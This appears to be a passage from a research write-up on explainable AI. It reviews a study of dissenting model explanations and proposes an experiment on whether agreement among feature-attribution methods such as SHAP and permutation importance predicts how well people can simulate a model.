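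In a controlled experiment for *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones with the help of a model that was wrong on 8 of 20 reviews. Some participants saw the model's prediction with an explanation. Others also saw a second model's opposite prediction and its explanation. The second group followed the first model's mistakes less often, and its overall accuracy was not significantly lower.

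People who saw the evidence for and against from a single model relied on it more than the second group did, so seeing arguments for both sides does not fully explain this result. But the second group also learned that another model disagreed with the prediction, which alone could have made them more cautious. The experiment had no condition that showed the second prediction without its explanation. It also provides little evidence about cases where two methods explain the same prediction differently.

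### A direct test

To test whether agreement shows that a model is easy to explain, researchers could start with formulas instead of trained models, because they would know the structure exactly and differences in accuracy or training couldn't affect the result. The test should include pairs in which the model with stronger interactions also has higher agreement. One possible pair is the nearly additive model $a+0.99b+0.98c+0.2bd+0.3cd$ and the model $3ab+2cd$, again with features that are −1 or 1. The first has a rho of 0.2 between SHAP and permutation importance and an interaction strength of 0.04, while both values are 1 for the second. If agreement measures ease of explanation, people should understand the second model better.

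The attribution methods should share one target, such as the variance of the model's output, and fill in missing features in the same way. SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence can all meet both conditions. For $3ab+2cd$, partial dependence gives every feature a score of zero, so the researchers would have to decide beforehand how to treat a method that doesn't rank the features. Running each method several times would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

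Agreement also needs a correction for chance. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_0$ the average for unrelated rankings, one common correction is

$$A_c=\frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

This score is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For the fraud explanations, overlaps of 53.0%, 41.0% and 23.5% become 0.50, 0.38 and 0.19. A stricter baseline would compare one method's explanation of a transaction with another method's explanation of a different transaction. This would remove agreement that arises only because both methods favour the same features in every case. Rho already averages zero by chance, but its spread depends on the number of features, so the models being compared should all have the same number of features.

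Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's decisions, could provide the human measure of difficulty. *CoAX* (2026) offers a possible format. Its 335 participants completed 10 training trials, then predicted a model's decisions in 18 trials with an explanation and 18 without. In a test of agreement, each participant would learn one model and see explanations from the same method, without knowing whether other methods agreed. Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points if scores had a standard deviation of 17.3 points. The standard deviation in their group with fully correct explanations was 23.7 points, so detecting the same difference would require about 94 people per group.

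The human result is hard to predict. $3ab+2cd$ is positive whenever $a$ and $b$ match, and the nearly additive model is positive whenever at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive. People may find the first rule just as easy to learn as the second, even though $3ab+2cd$ has interactions. A surrogate measure could favour either model, depending on the surrogate. To reproduce 95% of the variance, a surrogate that allows products needs two terms for $3ab+2cd$ and three for the nearly additive model, but a purely additive surrogate reproduces none of the variance of $3ab+2cd$. The researchers should therefore choose the surrogate before they see the human results.

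The main analysis would test whether people predict a model's outputs more accurately when attribution methods agree more about it, comparing models with the same number of features and interaction strength. A separate group could see two explanations of the same prediction, randomly chosen to either agree or conflict. Because the model and its prediction would stay the same, any difference in how often people followed the prediction would come from the explanations.
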